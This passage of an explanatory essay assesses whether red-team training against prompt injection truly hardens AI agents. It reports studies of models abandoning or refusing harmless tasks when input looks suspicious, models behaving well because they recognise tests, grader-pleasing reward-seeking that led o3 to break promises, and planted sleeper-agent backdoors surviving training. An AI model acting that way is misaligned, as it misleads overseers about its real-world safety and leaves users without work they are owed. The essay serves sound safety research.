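The scenarios were new to GPT-5.6, but it had been trained on attacks from the same attacker, GPT-Red. If GPT-Red tends to use certain methods, GPT-5.6 may have learned to resist those in particular. OpenAI also replayed the attacks that people had written for the contest. None succeeded, apart from one that the judge had marked wrongly. Those attackers were new to GPT-5.6, but they had written their attacks for older models and could not adapt them. A new group of skilled attackers working directly against GPT-5.6 would be a harder test than either of these.

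Anthropic's safeguards transferred poorly from its own automated attacker to professional red-teamers. In November 2025, improved safeguards cut the automated attacker's success rate against Opus 4.5 from 8.0 to 1.4 percent. On the newer test, which uses attacks from professional red-teamers, the best safeguards from that month cut the rate only from 17.6 to 16.7 percent.

The two tests also differed in their judge and in how much the model reasoned before acting. Still, anyone who had seen only the first result would have expected far more protection than the second one shows. Anthropic reports no successful attacks against Opus 5 on the harder test when its newer safeguards are in place. These safeguards include probes, which are detectors trained to spot injections, so this result concerns the software around the model more than the model itself.

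*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that stronger adaptive attacks get past published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, which is discouraging for anyone who relies on a fixed set of attacks.

Even brief training can carry over to new tests. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training to reduce ten kinds of failure, including compliance with jailbreaks. Each agent could train the target model for about 30 minutes on a single chip. The best methods reduced the failures they targeted, and the improvement carried over to a benchmark the agents had not worked on, to audits with longer conversations, and to models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues compared the same model before and after training, which rules out most other explanations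 for the improvement. But an attacker would adapt to the training, and a benchmark with fixed questions doesn't test for that.

### Why a more successful attacker can be a worse teacher

He and colleagues found a case in which the red team with the highest success rate did not produce the best training material. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on attacks from two automated methods, then tested the copies with three kinds of attack that neither had seen.

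| Source of the training attacks | Success rate while collecting them | Success rate of the strongest unseen attack after training |
|---|---|---|
| PISmith | 68.75% | 47.5% |
| RL-Hammer | 33.39% | 27.5% |

The better attacker left the weaker model. He and colleagues blame this partly on the attackers' habit of repeating themselves. Both methods have the attacking model write a group of attacks for the same goal, then give each attack a score based on its result $r$ (1 for a success and 0 for a failure), the group's average $\mu$ and its standard deviation $\sigma$:

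$$A = \frac{r - \mu}{\sigma}$$

If two attacks out of eight succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The formula then gives each success +1.73 and each failure −0.58, which makes the attacker more likely to repeat whatever the two successful attacks did. It gives no extra reward for finding a second method. If claiming that the user's task is already finished fools the model, the attacker may produce thousands of versions of that claim, and training the model on all of them may fix only one weakness.

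Both methods encourage some variety in the attacks, but mostly in their wording, so the attacker can satisfy them by rephrasing a sentence or adding irrelevant text. PIPETTE, the method that He and colleagues propose, breaks successful attacks down into recurring components and gives an extra reward for an attack that the known components can't explain. Attackers that adapt to each task had success rates between 0 and 10 percent against models trained this way on AgentDojo, the simulated workplace that CAISI also used.

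Two attack methods and one small model don't establish a general rule, but Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI ran into the same problem. When they trained an attacker against a single defender, it often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training it against many different defenders produced more variety. The number of successful attacks in a training set is therefore a poor guide to how much a model will learn from it, much as a phishing programme's lessons can't be judged by how many people clicked.

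### Learning the wrong lesson

A model can also pass its tests because training taught it something other than what the developer intended. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) was an early demonstration. The researchers built models that behaved badly when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. Adversarial training stopped the bad behaviour on the red team's prompts, which lacked the trigger, but the models still misbehaved when the trigger appeared. The training had taught them to recognise the trigger more precisely. Because the researchers planted the flaw themselves, the result shows that training can hide a flaw but doesn't show that it usually does.

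A model may behave well in a test only because it recognises the test. Schoen and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The models then took fewer covert actions, but they also recognised tests more often, which may explain some of the improvement. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training also generalised significantly worse to new situations when the model had been more aware of its graders.

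Recognition can rise even if nobody rewards it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a simulation in which a trait left out of the reward became more common whenever it was correlated with the quality the reward measured.

Suppose a model reasons that it is probably in a test in 10 percent of its attempts. It resists the attack in 90 percent of those attempts, but in only 60 percent of the others. If training makes attempts more common in proportion to how often they succeed, the share with test reasoning after one round is

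$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{0.10 \times 0.90 + 0.90 \times 0.60} = 0.14$$

After two more rounds of training, the model thinks it is being tested in 27 percent of the tests. Its failure rate in the tests has dropped from 37 to 32 percent, but it is exactly as vulnerable as before when it thinks a situation is real. If it thought it was being tested in every test, the failure rate would drop to 10 percent, while attacks that it took for real would still succeed 40 percent of the time.

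The same simulation suggests that training can't spread a trait that no attempt displays, because it has nothing to reinforce. But recent models already suspect quite often that they are being tested.

### Pleasing the grader

Højmark and colleagues studied a related problem that they call reward-seeking, in which a model does what it believes its grader rewards instead of what its developer wants. In ordinary training, the two usually lead to the same behaviour. To separate them, the researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both then faced a task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

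| Stage of OpenAI's o3 during training | Broke the promise if the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding tests, the models also increasingly followed the grader's preferences on harmless matters of style, such as which quotation marks to use. In another experiment, a different model that had learned to cheat on coding tests became more than twice as responsive to the grader's supposed preferences.

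This is strong evidence that beliefs about the grader drove behaviour, because the two copies differed only in which belief they had learned. It is weaker evidence about red-team training, because the o3 versions came from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training, and the researchers looked at coding and promise-keeping, not prompt injection.

The effect may not be universal either. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. The difference could lie in the models, their training or the details of the replication.

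If red-team training produced reward-seeking, a model might resist prompt injections because it expects a grader to check. Its test results would then be excellent, but its behaviour in real use would depend on whether it thought it was being scored.

Varied training might make this more likely. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) sets out a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait spread during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

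Varied training environments favor strategies that work everywhere over tricks that work in only one. Suppose a developer splits 10,000 training updates evenly across environments. A trick that works in only one environment gets 1,000 chances to be reinforced if there are ten environments, but only ten chances if there are 1,000. A strategy that works everywhere gets 10,000 chances in both cases. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which enough variety can make reward-seeking reasoning dominant by the end of training even when it is very rare at the start.

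That can be consistent with the finding that varied attacks make better training material, because "follow the user's instructions, whatever the web page says" also works in every environment. Variety should therefore help the model learn this intended lesson as well as reward-seeking. Which of the two it learns depends on how common each is at the start of training and how quickly each is rewarded.

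One possible remedy is to add situations in which pleasing the grader and serving the user require different actions. Højmark and colleagues doubt this will always work, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader wants will score well in those situations too.

### Refusals and abandoned tasks

An agent can reduce the success rate of attacks to zero by stopping work whenever it sees anything odd. He et al. warn that standard reinforcement learning can teach this behavior. It gives one score to a whole attempt, which doesn't show which step caused a failure, so the agent may learn to abandon the task or refuse the user whenever outside material looks suspicious. They therefore measure how often attacks succeed, how often the agent finishes the user's task under attack, and how often it finishes when there is no attack.

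Because attacks are rare, even a low error rate on harmless tasks can produce many errors for each attack prevented, as with genuine email at work. Suppose one task in 10,000 contains an injection, and training cuts the injections' success rate from 17.6 to 3.8 percent, the difference between Opus 4.5 and Opus 5. That prevents one hijacking in about 72,000 tasks. If the training also makes the agent wrongly abandon one harmless task in 1,000, it abandons about 72 for each hijacking prevented. That trade-off might still be worthwhile for an agent with access to a bank account.

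Good training can avoid most of this loss of usefulness. The models that He and colleagues trained finished harmless tasks almost as often as the originals. Ziegler and colleagues' final classifier blocked 24.5 percent of harmless sentences, compared with 25.5 percent for the original, so adversarial training added no false alarms to a classifier that was already very strict. Wallace and colleagues discourage their defender models from giving up by rewarding them for finishing the task. They say they also test for excessive refusal, but their main results for GPT-5.6 concern its resistance to attacks.

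Caution can also affect the attack success rate by changing which attacks are counted. Anthropic counts only attacks that reach the model, and an agent that takes a different route through a website may never encounter the malicious text. Opus 4.5 encountered fewer attacks than the newer models did, but it had the highest attack success rate among those it encountered. Counting all planted attacks would have made it look better.

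### The experiment that the phishing trials suggest

The phishing trials compared trained and untrained people who received the same emails. A developer could make a cleaner comparison with an AI model by keeping an exact copy of it from before the training.

Both copies would get the same amount of further training on the same tasks. Red-team attacks would appear in some of the tasks for only one copy, which would be rewarded for ignoring them and finishing the work. Any difference between the copies would then come from the attacks and not from the extra practice. Since two training runs can differ by chance, the developer should repeat the procedure with several pairs.

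The test attacks should come from people who haven't seen the training attacks and don't know which copy of the model they are attacking. A fixed set of attacks would give a clean comparison, but attackers should also get equal time to adapt to each copy. Otherwise, the trained copy might look safer only because nobody had looked for its particular weaknesses.

The hardest requirement is that the model can't tell the test from real use. The developer could hide the attacks in faithful reconstructions of real work sessions, ideally using injections that criminals had tried, and then run the same attacks in an obviously artificial setting. Suppose training cut the failure rate from 20 to 5 percent in the artificial setting but only from 20 to 15 percent in the realistic one. Two thirds of the apparent improvement would have depended on the setting, which would suggest that the model had learned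 to spot tests.

The experiment would need about 1,140 independent attacks on each copy to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 4 to 2 percent. Testers can easily run that many in simulation.

Published work includes most elements of a rigorous test, but in separate studies. Ziegler and colleagues randomly assigned attackers who didn't know which version they faced, and kept the amount of training equal, but they tested a story classifier on a familiar kind of attack. He and colleagues trained copies of the same model and tested them on unseen attacks, including adaptive ones, but in simulated workplaces that a capable model might recognise. In a smaller experiment, Wallace and colleagues trained the same kind of defender against different attackers and found that attackers that kept learning produced the most robust defenders, but they compared GPT-5.6 itself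 with older models.

Williams and colleagues have also nearly solved the problem of realism by simulating coding sessions that a model could barely distinguish from real ones. A test that planted withheld attacks in such sessions, and ran the sessions on both GPT-5.6 and a copy trained without GPT-Red's attacks, would come very close to the full experiment.
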